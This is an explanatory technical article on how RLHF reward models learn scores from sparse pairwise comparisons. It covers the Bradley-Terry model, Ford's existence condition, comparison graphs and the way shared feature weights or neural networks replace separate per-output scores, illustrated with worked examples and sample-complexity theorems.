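# Learning reward models from sparse comparisons by sharing parameters across outputs

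## Why can each output not simply be given its own score?

A reward model is a function that takes an output of an AI system and returns a numerical score, which is higher for outputs that people prefer. An output means a response together with its prompt, since the same sentence can be an excellent reply to one question and useless for another. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use reward models to turn human judgement into a quantity that training can optimise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model, by generating several responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Both uses require scores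 for a vast number of responses that no person will read.

The human judgement usually comes as comparisons. A language model produces two responses to a prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. The annotator may be a paid worker or, in some projects, another language model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the resulting dataset as a list of records, each holding a prompt, two responses and a label for the winner. Annotators don't give scores, so developers have to infer them from the wins and losses, usually with a statistical model much older than chatbots.

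### The Bradley-Terry model

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 to rate players in tournaments. It is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formulated it again in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes its later spread through sports statistics, psychometrics and the study of social choice.

Let each output $i$ have a score $r_i$, which may be any real number. The model assumes that an annotator prefers output $i$ to output $j$ with probability

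$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output with a 1-point lead wins 73% of the time, one with a 2-point lead wins 88%, and one with a 5-point lead wins 99.3%.

Sun and colleagues give assumptions under which annotators' choices would follow exactly this curve. Every output has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each output and always picks the higher total, so annotators disagree only because their biases differ. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two outputs follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the difference is normally distributed instead, the result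 is the Thurstone model, which has a slightly different curve and much the same difficulties when comparisons are scarce.

The usual way to fit the scores is maximum likelihood: choose the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent of one another, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms of those probabilities add up, so maximising the likelihood comes to the same thing as minimising the loss

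$$L(r) = -\sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

The sum runs over all comparisons, with $w$ for the winner and $l$ for the loser. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when the winner trails by 2. In training, each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by an amount proportional to $1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. This push weakens as the winner's lead grows but never reaches zero.

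The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant $c$ to every score leaves every probability and the loss unchanged, because $(r_i+c)-(r_j+c)=r_i-r_j$. A score of 3.2 therefore has no meaning on its own. Statisticians handle this shift invariance with a convention, for instance by requiring the scores to sum to zero or by fixing one object's score at zero. The convention is harmless if the data leave only a single constant undetermined, but with very few comparisons they leave many undetermined.

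The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to rankings of three or more outputs. It treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best output left, where the probability of choosing output $i$ is proportional to $e^{r_i}$.

### The same formula on a leaderboard

The Bradley-Terry model is already used successfully in AI on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better reply. Each chatbot receives a score, and the replies serve only as matches between chatbots. Sun and colleagues, citing figures published in 2024, count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, which gives each model over 26,000 matches on average. In 2026, Arena, the company behind the site, reported more than 82 million votes across all its leaderboards, some of which rank image and video generators. Smaller leaderboards also collect thousands of votes per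 model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* lists models with roughly 7,400 to 23,800 votes each.

Separate scores work well for this leaderboard. It needs only 130 scores, there are thousands of votes to estimate each one, and it does not have to rate a chatbot that has no votes yet.

Reward modelling applies the same formula to data with a very different structure. The objects are outputs, and a typical dataset contains each output once, compared with one other response to the same prompt. A dataset with $N$ outputs therefore has only about $N/2$ comparisons. HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, has about 160,000 comparisons for 320,000 outputs in the tabulation by Fang and colleagues. Giving each output its own score would mean estimating twice as many unknowns as there are observations, and each observation is a single bit.

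Separate scores cannot be estimated here because of which outputs the comparisons connect. This problem is more basic than the poor ratio, since a shortage of data often makes estimates rough without making estimation impossible.

### The comparison graph and Ford's condition

The comparison graph has a point for every output and a link between any two outputs that annotators have compared. It is connected if a path of links joins every pair of points. Otherwise, it consists of separate pieces.

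The model can rank two outputs that were never compared directly if a chain of comparisons connects them. If X tends to beat Y and Y tends to beat Z, the model scores X above Z, and the sum of the two score gaps predicts the result of comparing X with Z. On a leaderboard, many such chains connect almost every pair of chatbots. No chain connects two separate pieces of a comparison graph, so the data can't show how the scores in one piece relate to the scores in the other.

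*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that the comparisons must connect all the outputs for a full set of scores to exist, but that this is not sufficient, because it also matters which outputs won. The mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition in 1957. Finite maximum-likelihood scores exist, and are unique up to the common constant, if and only if, for every way of dividing the outputs into two non-empty groups, some output in each group has beaten some output in the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from each winner to the output it beat, we must be able to get from every output to every other by following the arrows.

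The condition can fail in two ways, and in both cases the matches do not determine the scores. In the first, groups A and B have met, and A won every match between them. Adding a positive constant $t$ to every score in A leaves the differences within each group unchanged but increases A's scores relative to B's, which makes the recorded outcomes more probable. The likelihood keeps rising as $t$ grows, so no finite set of scores is best. In the second, the groups never met. Adding $t$ to the scores in A then does not change the likelihood, so infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well.

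Even a pair that has played several matches can violate the condition. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives an example in which player A beats player B five times in a row. If $p$ is A's chance of winning, the likelihood is proportional to $p^5$, which is highest at $p=1$, and a probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite gap between the scores. This estimate correctly summarizes the likelihood but is an absurd forecast, since five games cannot establish that B will never win.

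Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, derived the fitted probabilities for every pair of objects when Ford's condition fails. If chains of wins lead both from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $i$, the fitted probability that $i$ beats $j$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. If chains lead only from $i$ to $j$, the fitted probability is 1. If no chain leads either way, the fitted probability can take any value from 0 to 1 in a maximum-likelihood solution. They also note that when a standard fitting routine reaches its iteration limit without converging, the usual cause is that some of the maximum-likelihood scores do not exist.

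### How many comparisons would be enough?

Data in which each output appears only once cannot meet Ford's condition. When one of Ford's two groups is a single output, the condition requires that output to have at least one win and at least one loss, but an output compared once has only one or the other. Each comparison produces exactly one win, so $N$ outputs need at least $N$ comparisons. A dataset with $N/2$ comparisons therefore fails the condition, regardless of which outputs are paired and which ones win.

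The standard model for comparing randomly chosen pairs of outputs is the Erdős–Rényi random graph, which links each of the $N(N-1)/2$ possible pairs independently with the same probability $p$. An output has no links with probability about $e^{-pN}$, so the expected number of isolated outputs is about $Ne^{-pN}$. Setting $p = c\log N/N$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm, turns this into $N^{1-c}$, which grows with $N$ when $c$ is below 1 and shrinks towards zero when $c$ is above 1. The graph as a whole also becomes connected at $c=1$. Since the expected number of links is about $pN^2/2$, connecting the graph takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}N\log N$ comparisons. With random pairing, any method that gives each output its own score therefore needs on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons.

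Even when comparisons connect all the outputs, the scores may not be finite. In *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model*, Han, Ye and colleagues (2020) simulated networks of 1,000 to 15,000 equally strong competitors with $p$ set to exactly $\log N/N$, which gave each competitor between 7 and 10 matches on average. They ran each simulation 1,000 times, and no run met Ford's condition. The calculation for isolated outputs explains why if we count losses instead of links. Equally strong competitors lose each match with probability one half, so about $Ne^{-pN/2}=\sqrt{N}$ of them have no losses, or some 32 out of 1,000. Such cases become rare only when the link probability is at least about twice as large, which is still of order $\log N/N$.

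Even finite scores can be inaccurate. In the same study, a link probability of $(\log N)^3/N$ yielded finite scores, with about 330 matches per competitor at $N=1{,}000$, but the largest relative error in a competitor's estimated strength, $e^{r_i}$, averaged 0.48. At $N=15{,}000$, with almost 900 matches per competitor, this average fell to 0.32.

That study proved that the largest error vanishes as $N$ grows when the link probability is at least $(\log N)^3/N$, and Sun and colleagues quote the matching figure of $N\log^3 N$ comparisons as the best known. According to Fang and colleagues, Chen, Gao and Zhang proved in 2022 that ordinary maximum likelihood succeeds at a lower link probability, of order $\log N/N$, which is optimal. An earlier paper had shown the same for a version with a penalty on large scores. On the order of $N\log N$ comparisons are therefore both necessary and sufficient,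 so a better proof could not lower the requirement further.

In a random graph, the average number of comparisons per object has to exceed $\log N$ for the graph to be connected. The table below compares real datasets with that threshold. The first three columns come from Fang and colleagues, and the others are calculated from them.

| Dataset | Objects with a score ($N$) | Comparisons | Comparisons per object | $\log N$ |
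|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA basketball | 30 teams | 72,600 | 4,840 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (a smaller dataset) | 53 chatbots | 136,000 | about 5,130 | 4.0 |
| ATP tennis | 1,800 players | 130,000 | about 144 | 7.5 |
| Top-level chess | 8,600 players | 65,000 | about 15 | 9.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 320,000 outputs | 160,000 | 1 | 12.7 |

The leaderboard has more than a thousand times as many comparisons as the threshold requires, while HH-RLHF has only about a thirteenth as many as it would need. Connecting its 320,000 outputs by random pairing would take about 2 million comparisons. Giving nearly all of them both a win and a loss would take about 4 million, or 25 times what the dataset contains.

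More annotation of the usual kind would not connect the graph of comparisons. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt rather than random pairs, so no link joins responses to different prompts, and the graph has at least as many separate pieces as there are distinct prompts. Collecting ten times as many judgements on the same prompts would add links within pieces but none between them.

Newer theory covers uneven designs. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) allows each pair of objects its own probability of being compared. The paper proves that all the estimated score differences converge to the true ones if the true scores stay within a bounded range and the smallest comparison probability exceeds the $\log N/N$ threshold by a further logarithmic factor. Above that minimum, the probabilities can vary freely between pairs. But two responses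 to different prompts ordinarily have no chance of being compared, so the smallest probability is zero and the guarantee does not apply.

Their error bound has a physical reading. Picture each output as a junction in an electrical circuit and each comparison as a wire of unit resistance. Let $R_{ij}$ be the effective resistance between $i$ and $j$, the value a meter would show with one probe on each. It is low when many short chains of comparisons join the two outputs and high when the chains are few or long. Up to a constant factor, and with high probability, the error in the estimated difference between $i$ and $j$ is at most

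$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log N} + \frac{(\log N)^2}{\lambda_2},$$

where $\lambda_2$, the spectral gap, measures how well the graph as a whole hangs together. Between outputs in separate pieces no current can flow. The resistance is infinite, $\lambda_2$ is zero, and the bound has nothing to offer.

### Eight outputs in four pairs

A small case makes all of this concrete. Take four prompts with two responses each, which gives eight outputs: A and B answer the first prompt, C and D the second, E and F the third, G and H the fourth. An annotator compares the two responses to each prompt once and prefers A, C, E and G. The comparison graph consists of four separate links. The loss is

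$$L = -\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-\log\sigma(r_C-r_D)-\log\sigma(r_E-r_F)-\log\sigma(r_G-r_H).$$

Each term depends only on one difference. The first term is 0.313 when A scores 1 point higher than B, 0.0067 when the lead is 5, and 0.000045 when it is 10. The term keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, so the best value of $r_A-r_B$ is infinite, as are the best values of the other three differences. An optimiser that minimises this loss step by step will keep pushing the scores in each pair apart, and the final scores will depend mainly on when it is stopped.

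The data also don't determine how outputs from different pairs compare. Adding 100 to the scores of both A and B changes neither $r_A-r_B$ nor the loss. The same holds for each of the other pairs, so the data leave four constants open, where a connected graph would leave one. These constants can be chosen to place A above C, below D, or level with H. In Butler and Whelan's classification, the fitted probability that A beats B is 1, and the fitted probability that A beats C is arbitrary. The fitted scores therefore only reproduce the annotator's four judgements.

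### What a penalty on large scores can repair

The standard remedy for infinite estimates is a ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda\sum_i r_i^2$ to the loss, where the analyst chooses $\lambda > 0$. The penalty grows with the size of the scores, so the estimates stay finite. Glickman notes that this works even when the groups of competitors are disconnected, and that it also removes the free constant, because among all shifted versions of the same scores, the penalty is smallest for the one whose mean is zero.

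For the eight outputs the solution is easy to find. Within each pair the penalty is smallest when the two scores lie at equal distances on either side of zero, and the gap $d$ between them then satisfies

$$1-\sigma(d) = \lambda d.$$

The left side is the push from the comparison, and the right side is the pull of the penalty. All four pairs satisfy the same equation, so they all have the same solution.

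| Penalty $\lambda$ | Score of A, C, E and G | Score of B, D, F and H | Fitted chance that A beats B | that A beats C | that A beats D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 1 | arbitrary | arbitrary |
| 0.01 | 1.68 | −1.68 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | −0.82 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The scores are now finite and unique, but the order across pairs comes from the penalty alone. For any value of $\lambda$, all four winners get the same score and all four losers get the same lower score. Suppose that A and B are both wrong answers to an arithmetic question, and A won because it is more politely worded. C and D are both correct, and D lost only because it is long-winded. The penalised fit with $\lambda=0.1$ puts A above D with 84% confidence, the same as for A over B, a pair that an annotator did compare. Nobody compared A with D, and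 most people would choose D.

This happens because minimising the penalised loss amounts to assuming in advance that every score comes from the same bell curve centred on zero. Each pair is then centred on the same point, and a win over any opponent counts as a win over an average one. In a sports league, where teams meet many common opponents, this assumption only moderates what the results already establish. Glickman fitted the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season, which connect all 30 teams. The ridge penalty reduced the gap between the top team, Milwaukee, and the bottom team, Colorado, from 1.365 to 0.820 but left both in place. In the eight-output example, the comparisons establish no order across pairs for the penalty to moderate.

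Glickman's own alternative makes the hidden assumption easy to see. He adds a "phantom player" of fixed strength zero and credits each real competitor with one win and one loss against it, each with weight $\rho$. For small scores, this has nearly the same effect as a ridge penalty with $\lambda=\rho/4$. On the comparison graph, the phantom player is a new point linked to all the others, so the graph becomes connected and Ford's condition holds. But these links are invented, and every competitor has the same balanced record on them, so they make the scores finite and unique without adding any information about which output is better.

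If reward models only ranked the responses already in the dataset, the missing order across prompts would do limited harm, because a system that answers a question needs to choose only among answers to that question. But then nobody would need a reward model, since the annotators have already recorded which response won.

A reward model must score responses that appear after the comparisons have been collected, and a table of separate scores has no entry for them. The fitted model consists of $N$ numbers for $N$ known outputs. A new output, even one that differs from a known output by a single comma, is an additional unknown with no comparisons attached. Its score could be anything without a penalty, and is exactly zero with a ridge penalty, because the penalty is then the only term that contains it. All new outputs therefore tie, regardless of quality, above all the known losers and below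 all the known winners. Collecting more comparisons does not help, even at the rate of $N\log N$. A hundred-word response built from a vocabulary of ten thousand words can take $10^{400}$ forms, and although only a tiny share of them make sense, a language model in training will keep producing responses that are not in any dataset.

Sports analysts have the same difficulty with a team that has not yet played a match. Sun and colleagues observe that analysts predict such a team's strength from known features, such as its line-up or funding. A reward model can likewise predict an output's score from the output's features.

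## How do shared parameters make up for missing comparisons?

When a model computes each output's score as a function of its features, a comparison between two outputs also gives information about every other output with similar features. In 1973, Springall proposed the simplest such function for the Bradley-Terry model, a weighted sum of the features. Sun and colleagues describe later versions that used splines (smooth curves joined end to end) or neural networks.

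### From separate scores to shared weights

Describe each output $i$ by a list of $d$ numbers $x_i$, its features. A feature can be as plain as 1 if an answer cites a source and 0 if it does not. The score is the weighted sum $r_i = w\cdot x_i = w_1x_{i1}+\dots+w_dx_{id}$, with the same weights $w$ for every output. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(w\cdot x_i - w\cdot x_j) = \sigma\big(w\cdot(x_i-x_j)\big).$$

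This is Bradley-Terry regression. It is a form of logistic regression, the standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. Here the numbers are the differences between the features of two outputs. There are $d$ weights to estimate, however many outputs the dataset contains.

Separate scores are a special case. Fang and colleagues show that the classical model is a logistic regression in which each output has its own feature, equal to 1 for that output and 0 for all others. Then $d=N$, and each weight is the score of one output. No two outputs share a feature, so only chains of comparisons can relate them.

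Most reward models for language models follow the same pattern. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers usually add a small linear head to a language model to turn its final hidden state into one number. The hidden state is the list of numbers with which the language model represents the output. It serves as the embedding $x_i$, and the head holds the weights $w$. Some developers use a small neural network as the head, so that $r_i=f(x_i)$ for a nonlinear function $f$, but the loss does not change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly defines reward-model training in general as logistic regression on reward differences.

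### One weight from a hundred unconnected pairs

Suppose each of 100 prompts has two answers that are identical except that one cites a source. An annotator judges each pair once and prefers the answer with the source 73 times. The comparison graph splits the 200 answers into 100 disconnected pairs, so the data cannot determine a separate score for each answer.

With the single feature "cites a source", the feature difference between the citing answer and the other one is 1 in every pair. The loss becomes

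$$L(w) = -73\log\sigma(w) - 27\log\sigma(-w),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $73\,(1-\sigma(w)) = 27\,\sigma(w)$. The solution is $\sigma(w)=0.73$, or $w=\ln(73/27)\approx 0.99$. Separate scores treat the data as 100 different questions with one trial each. The shared weight turns them into 100 trials of one question, and the 27 defeats now keep the estimate finite.

The curvature of the loss at its minimum determines how precise the estimate is. The curvature is $100\times0.73\times0.27=19.7$, so the standard error is $1/\sqrt{19.7}\approx0.23$. A 95% confidence interval for the weight runs from 0.55 to 1.44, which means the citing answer would win between 63% and 81% of the time. Four times as many pairs would halve the standard error.

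The weight also applies to answers written after the annotator finished. If two new answers to a new prompt differ only in a citation, the model predicts a 73% chance that the one with the citation is preferred. But the model has to give every answer with a citation the same score, even if the source is invented. Some of the 27 defeats may be due to annotator noise and others to bad citations, but a model with one feature cannot distinguish the two.

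Reward models score outputs using only the shared weights, with no separate score for each output, so two outputs with identical features must receive identical scores. Statisticians do add separate scores when they model athletes, who play many matches. Fang and colleagues point out that in those models, features that never change between comparisons add nothing identifiable without further constraints, because changing the separate scores can cancel any change in a weight. In a reward dataset, where each output appears once, separate scores could absorb the effect of every feature.

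### What replaces a connected graph

In the eight-output example, a ridge penalty ranked A, a polite but wrong answer, above D, a correct but long-winded answer to another prompt. Now use three features instead of separate scores: correct, polite and concise. Suppose the data contain 100 pairs that differ only in politeness, 100 that differ only in concision and 100 that differ only in correctness. The polite answer wins 73 times, the concise one also 73 times, and the correct one 95 times. The weights are then 0.99, 0.99 and $\ln(95/5)\approx2.94$. If A is polite and concise but wrong, and D is correct but neither polite nor concise, then

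$$r_A-r_D \approx 0.99+0.99-2.94 = -0.96,$$

and the model gives D a 72% chance of beating A.

No chain of comparisons connects A with D. Score gaps add up along a chain because neighbouring comparisons share an output. Here, the gaps from three unrelated prompts add up to the gap between A and D because their feature differences do. The data determine the predicted gap for a new pair whenever its feature difference is a weighted sum of feature differences among the compared pairs. They determine all $d$ weights if the observed differences span the whole feature space, meaning that the table of differences, with one row per comparison and one column per feature, has rank $d$. Fang and colleagues give a related rank condition for models that combine separate scores with features, and observe that comparisons need not be connected when a shared function produces the scores.

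With shared parameters, a gap in the data is a direction in feature space along which no compared pair differs. Without the 100 pairs that differ in correctness, the data would not determine the weight on correctness, and the order of A and D would again be arbitrary, even if we added more pairs that differ only in politeness.

Comparing only responses to the same prompt leaves some directions uncovered, because a feature that depends on the prompt alone, such as its topic, has the same value for both responses and cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* states more generally that adding to the scores any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every such preference probability unchanged. This does no harm when the reward model chooses among answers to one question, so the differences need to span only the directions in which those answers can differ. But A and D answer different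 prompts, so their predicted order depends on the assumption that only the three features affect the score and the prompt adds nothing of its own.

Ford's requirement about wins and losses also has a counterpart when outputs share parameters. Let $x_w-x_l$ be the winner's features minus the loser's. If some direction $v$ satisfies $v\cdot(x_w-x_l)\ge0$ in every comparison, and the inequality is strict in at least one, then moving the weights along $v$ keeps improving the fit, so no finite weights are best. When each output has only its own private feature, Ford's requirement rules out such a direction, with $v$ equal to 1 for the outputs in one group and 0 for the rest. In the citation example, the estimate would be infinite only if the citing answers won or lost all 100 comparisons. With many features, such a direction is easy to find. It always exists if the observed differences are linearly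 independent, which requires at least as many features as comparisons. Sharing parameters therefore does not by itself remove the need for regularisation.

### Error in proportion to $d/n$

Call the feature difference in comparison $k$ $z_k$, and the true probability of its outcome $p_k$. If the model is correct and the number of comparisons $n$ is large relative to $d$, textbook theory gives the estimated weights a covariance matrix of about $H^{-1}$, where $H=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,z_kz_k^\top$. The squared error in the predicted score gap for a feature difference $z$ is then on average $z^\top H^{-1}z$. Averaging this over the comparisons in the data, each weighted by $p_k(1-p_k)$, gives

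$$\frac1n\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,z_k^\top H^{-1}z_k = \frac1n\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}H) = \frac dn.$$

The number of outputs does not appear in this formula. In the citation example, $d/n$ is 0.01, and dividing it by $0.73\times0.27$ gives 0.051, whose square root is the standard error of 0.23 found above. The circuit picture from the previous section is the special case where features are private. There, $z^\top H^{-1}z$ is the effective resistance between two outputs in the comparison graph, with each wire weighted by $p_k(1-p_k)$ and a generalised inverse in place of $H^{-1}$.

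HH-RLHF has 160,000 comparisons. Giving each of its 320,000 outputs a separate score would put $d/n$ at 2, far outside the range in which the formula is valid. Sharing parameters through a linear head on an embedding of 2,048 numbers, a typical size for a small language model, reduces $d/n$ to 0.013. The typical error in the score gap between evenly matched answers is then $2\sqrt{d/n}\approx0.23$ points. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues (2023) and Fan and colleagues (2024) for more formal bounds for linear scores. A better rate is possible when most entries in the weight vector are zero.

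The rate is an average over pairs like those in the data, so the error can be much larger for a rare kind of difference. Suppose only 20 of the 160,000 pairs have one answer that cites a source and one that doesn't, and the citing answer again wins 73% of the time. The standard error of the weight on citing a source is then at least 0.50, whatever the other 159,980 comparisons contain.

The formula also assumes that some set of weights reproduces the true scores. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower limit on regret, the true value lost by acting on learned rewards instead of the real ones. For any learning method, there is a true reward on which its expected regret is at least this large. One part of the limit comes from statistical noise. The other is of the same order as the error in the chosen function family's best approximation of the true reward. In the citation example, more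 pairs would shrink the standard error, but the model still wouldn't recognise an invented source.

### Ranking with features

Computer scientists studying ranking found another way to achieve a similar reduction in the number of comparisons needed. *Inductive Pairwise Ranking* (Niranjan and Rajkumar, 2017) considers $N$ items, each with $d$ known features, where $d$ is much smaller than $N$. Its model is broader than Bradley-Terry regression. An item's strength against an opponent includes a weighted sum of the item's own features, plus a term that multiplies its features with the opponent's through an unknown $d\times d$ matrix. This second term allows circular preferences, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. If the matrix is zero, only the weighted sum remains.

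Their algorithm treats the win probabilities of all pairs as a large table with most entries missing. It uses the features to fill in the table, then ranks the items by their estimated pairwise wins. About $d^2\log N$ randomly chosen pairs suffice, whereas ranking unrelated items without features still takes at least about $N\log N$. The algorithm gets below that limit because it ranks positions in feature space, so an item's features determine its place in the ranking.

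Ignoring constant factors, 100,000 items with 10 features would need about 1,150 pairs instead of 1.15 million. The saving disappears when $d^2$ exceeds $N$. For 320,000 outputs, this happens at 566 features, and with 2,048 features the bound is 53 million pairs, compared with 4 million for separate scores. The bound contains $d^2$ because the broader model has a $d\times d$ matrix, not because it uses features. In the experiments, the method recovered a good ranking on standard preference datasets from as few as 10% of the pairs. Every reward dataset is far sparser than this, since 10% of the pairs among 320,000 outputs would be about 5 billion comparisons.

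A long feature list may also contain much repetition. Saha and Rajkumar (2018), in *Ranking with Features*, used the linear Bradley-Terry regression above and asked how many items are independent of one another. Their relation graph links items with related features, regardless of which items were compared. An independent set is a set of items with no links among them, and $k$ is the size of the largest such set. The main assumption is that the feature lists of the $k$ items in this set are linearly independent and that every other item's features are a weighted sum of theirs. The scores of the $k$ items then determine all the others, because the weighted sum that gives an item's features also gives its score.

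In their proof, Saha and Rajkumar first assume that the exact win probability is known for each compared pair, so each pair gives one linear equation in the $k$ unknown scores. They show that the equations can be solved if each item can be matched to a different equation in which it appears. About $k\log k$ random pairs are enough to make such a matching likely. When only repeated noisy comparisons of each pair are available, they estimate the scores by least squares. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no other method could do substantially better.

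| Relation graph among $N$ items | Pairs needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Every item related to every other | a fixed number, for a given chance of failure |
| $r$ separate groups, all items related within each | $r\log r$ |
| No items related | $N\log N$ |
| A star (one central item related to all others) | $N\log N$ |
| A cycle (each item related to two neighbours) | $N\log N$ |

A star or a cycle has many relations, but at least about half of its items form an independent set, so features help little there. Saha and Rajkumar report that their algorithm clearly outperformed earlier ones, both on synthetic data that followed the model and on real preference data that may not have.

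For embeddings of 2,048 numbers, $k$ is at most 2,048 and $k\log k$ is about 15,600, well below the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF. But the guarantee does not directly apply to reward datasets, because it requires randomly chosen pairs and several independent comparisons of each pair. A reward dataset instead pairs responses to the same prompt and usually compares each pair once. The guarantee also requires the score to be exactly linear in the features.

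### A convergence theorem for neural networks

Sun and colleagues drop the requirement of linearity. Their theorem, which they also published in a peer-reviewed version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), covers reward models that pass an embedding through a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network made of successive layers. It rests on several assumptions:

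- The embedding is known and fixed, with each of its $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward depends on the output only through it.
- The true reward is smooth to degree $\beta$. With $\beta=2$, for instance, its slope changes at a limited rate.
- Preference probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1. The share of comparisons in which one side's chance is at most $t$ must not exceed a constant times $t^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.
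- The network has bounded weights, many of them zero, and a size that grows with $n$ in a prescribed way. Training must also get close to the lowest possible loss.

The theorem measures error by comparing the true preference probabilities with the predicted ones. It averages the logarithm of their ratio, capped at a constant $B$ so that a single very bad prediction cannot make the average infinite. For large $n$ this error is at most a constant times

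$$B\,\phi_n\,L\,(\log n)^2, \qquad \phi_n = c\; n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $c$ is at most 16. The expression tends to zero as $n$ grows, so the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones. A corollary extends this to the score gaps in a large part of the embedding space. The error in a gap carries a factor of $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 for an even match and about 100 when one side wins 99% of the time.

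None of this requires the outputs to form a connected graph or the two responses to share a prompt. Applying the same function to both outputs also improves the rate, which depends on the dimension $d$ of a single embedding. An unrestricted network that took both embeddings at once would have a $2d$-dimensional input, and it might not give a score for a single output.

At realistic sizes, the rate is very slow. With $\beta=2$, $\alpha=1$ and $d=2{,}048$, the exponent is $4/2052$, or about 0.002. The factor $n^{-4/2052}$ falls only from 1 at $n=1$ to 0.98 at $n=40{,}000$. Halving it would require multiplying the number of comparisons by $2^{513}$, roughly $10^{154}$. Because $(\log n)^2$ grows faster than this factor shrinks, the bound grows with more data until $n$ passes about $10^{445}$, even with a fixed number of layers. At $n=40{,}000$, the known factors multiplying $B$ come to more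 than 1,700 per layer. Since the measured error cannot exceed $B$ by definition, the bound is uninformative there unless the unspecified constant is tiny.

This slow rate is an example of the curse of dimensionality. A smooth but otherwise arbitrary function of 2,048 variables can vary independently in an enormous number of small regions, and 40,000 comparisons leave nearly all of them empty. With $d=10$, the exponent would be $4/14$ and the factor at $n=40{,}000$ would be about 0.05. The theorem therefore shows that the method is consistent, meaning it would reach the right answer with unlimited data, but does not explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons, as they did in Sun and colleagues' own experiments.

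### Clear preferences and the choice of the best answer

A reward model used to pick an answer does not need accurate scores as long as the best answer scores highest. In the citation example, the estimated weight of 0.99 is more than four standard errors above zero, so we can be confident that citing is better while still being unsure by how much. If the citing answer had won only 53 times, the weight would have been 0.12 with a standard error of 0.20, and even its sign would have been uncertain.

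*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on this observation. It defines regret as the true score of the best response minus that of the response the reward model picks, averaged over prompts. Its margin condition limits how often the best response is only slightly preferred. For any alternative response, the share of prompts on which the best response's chance of beating it is within $t$ of one half must be at most a constant times $t^{\mu/(1-\mu)}$. When $\mu$ is near 1, such close calls are very rare.

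If the mean squared error of the scores is $E$, regret is at most a constant times $E^{1/(3-2\mu)}$. The exponent is $1/3$ without the margin condition and approaches 1 as $\mu$ approaches 1. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 bounds regret by about 0.22 without the margin condition and by close to 0.01 when $\mu$ is near 1. This bound holds however the scores are learned, including with a linear head.

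The previous theorem requires probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1 because near-certain wins make it hard to estimate the size of a score gap. The condition here serves a different aim, estimating the gap's sign, which is hard when two answers are nearly tied. A dataset whose better answers mostly win between 70% and 90% of the time would suit both.

For deep networks, Luo and colleagues combine the margin result with a bound on the score error, and regret then falls, up to logarithms, at the rate

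$$n^{-\frac{\beta}{(d+2\beta)(3-2\mu)}}.$$

With $\beta=2$ and $d=2{,}048$, this factor is still 0.99 at $n=40{,}000$ in the best case, where $\mu$ is near 1. Clear preferences at most triple the exponent, while the dimension makes it hundreds of times smaller.

The deep-network guarantee also covers only a fixed, finite set of possible responses, each with its own smooth function of the prompt. It assumes that the graph of comparisons among these responses is well connected, with a spectral gap that stays above a positive constant, although shared features were meant to make a connected graph unnecessary. The guarantee suits a system that picks from a short menu, such as two standard replies, but not one that writes free text, where almost every response is new.

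Luo and colleagues ran simulations that match the setting of the theory, using prompts described by 10 numbers, two possible responses, a wavy true reward and 16,384 training comparisons. They trained networks with 64 to about 20 million parameters, 50 times each. Regret fell as the networks grew and then rose again, though a broad range of sizes did nearly as well as the best. In another experiment, they made 10% to 80% of the training and evaluation comparisons ambiguous, with win probabilities between 40% and 60%. As the share of ambiguous comparisons grew, regret increased and varied more between runs. These results support the role of clear preferences in 10 dimensions, but the simulations did not include embeddings with thousands of dimensions.

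### Why 40,000 comparisons can be enough

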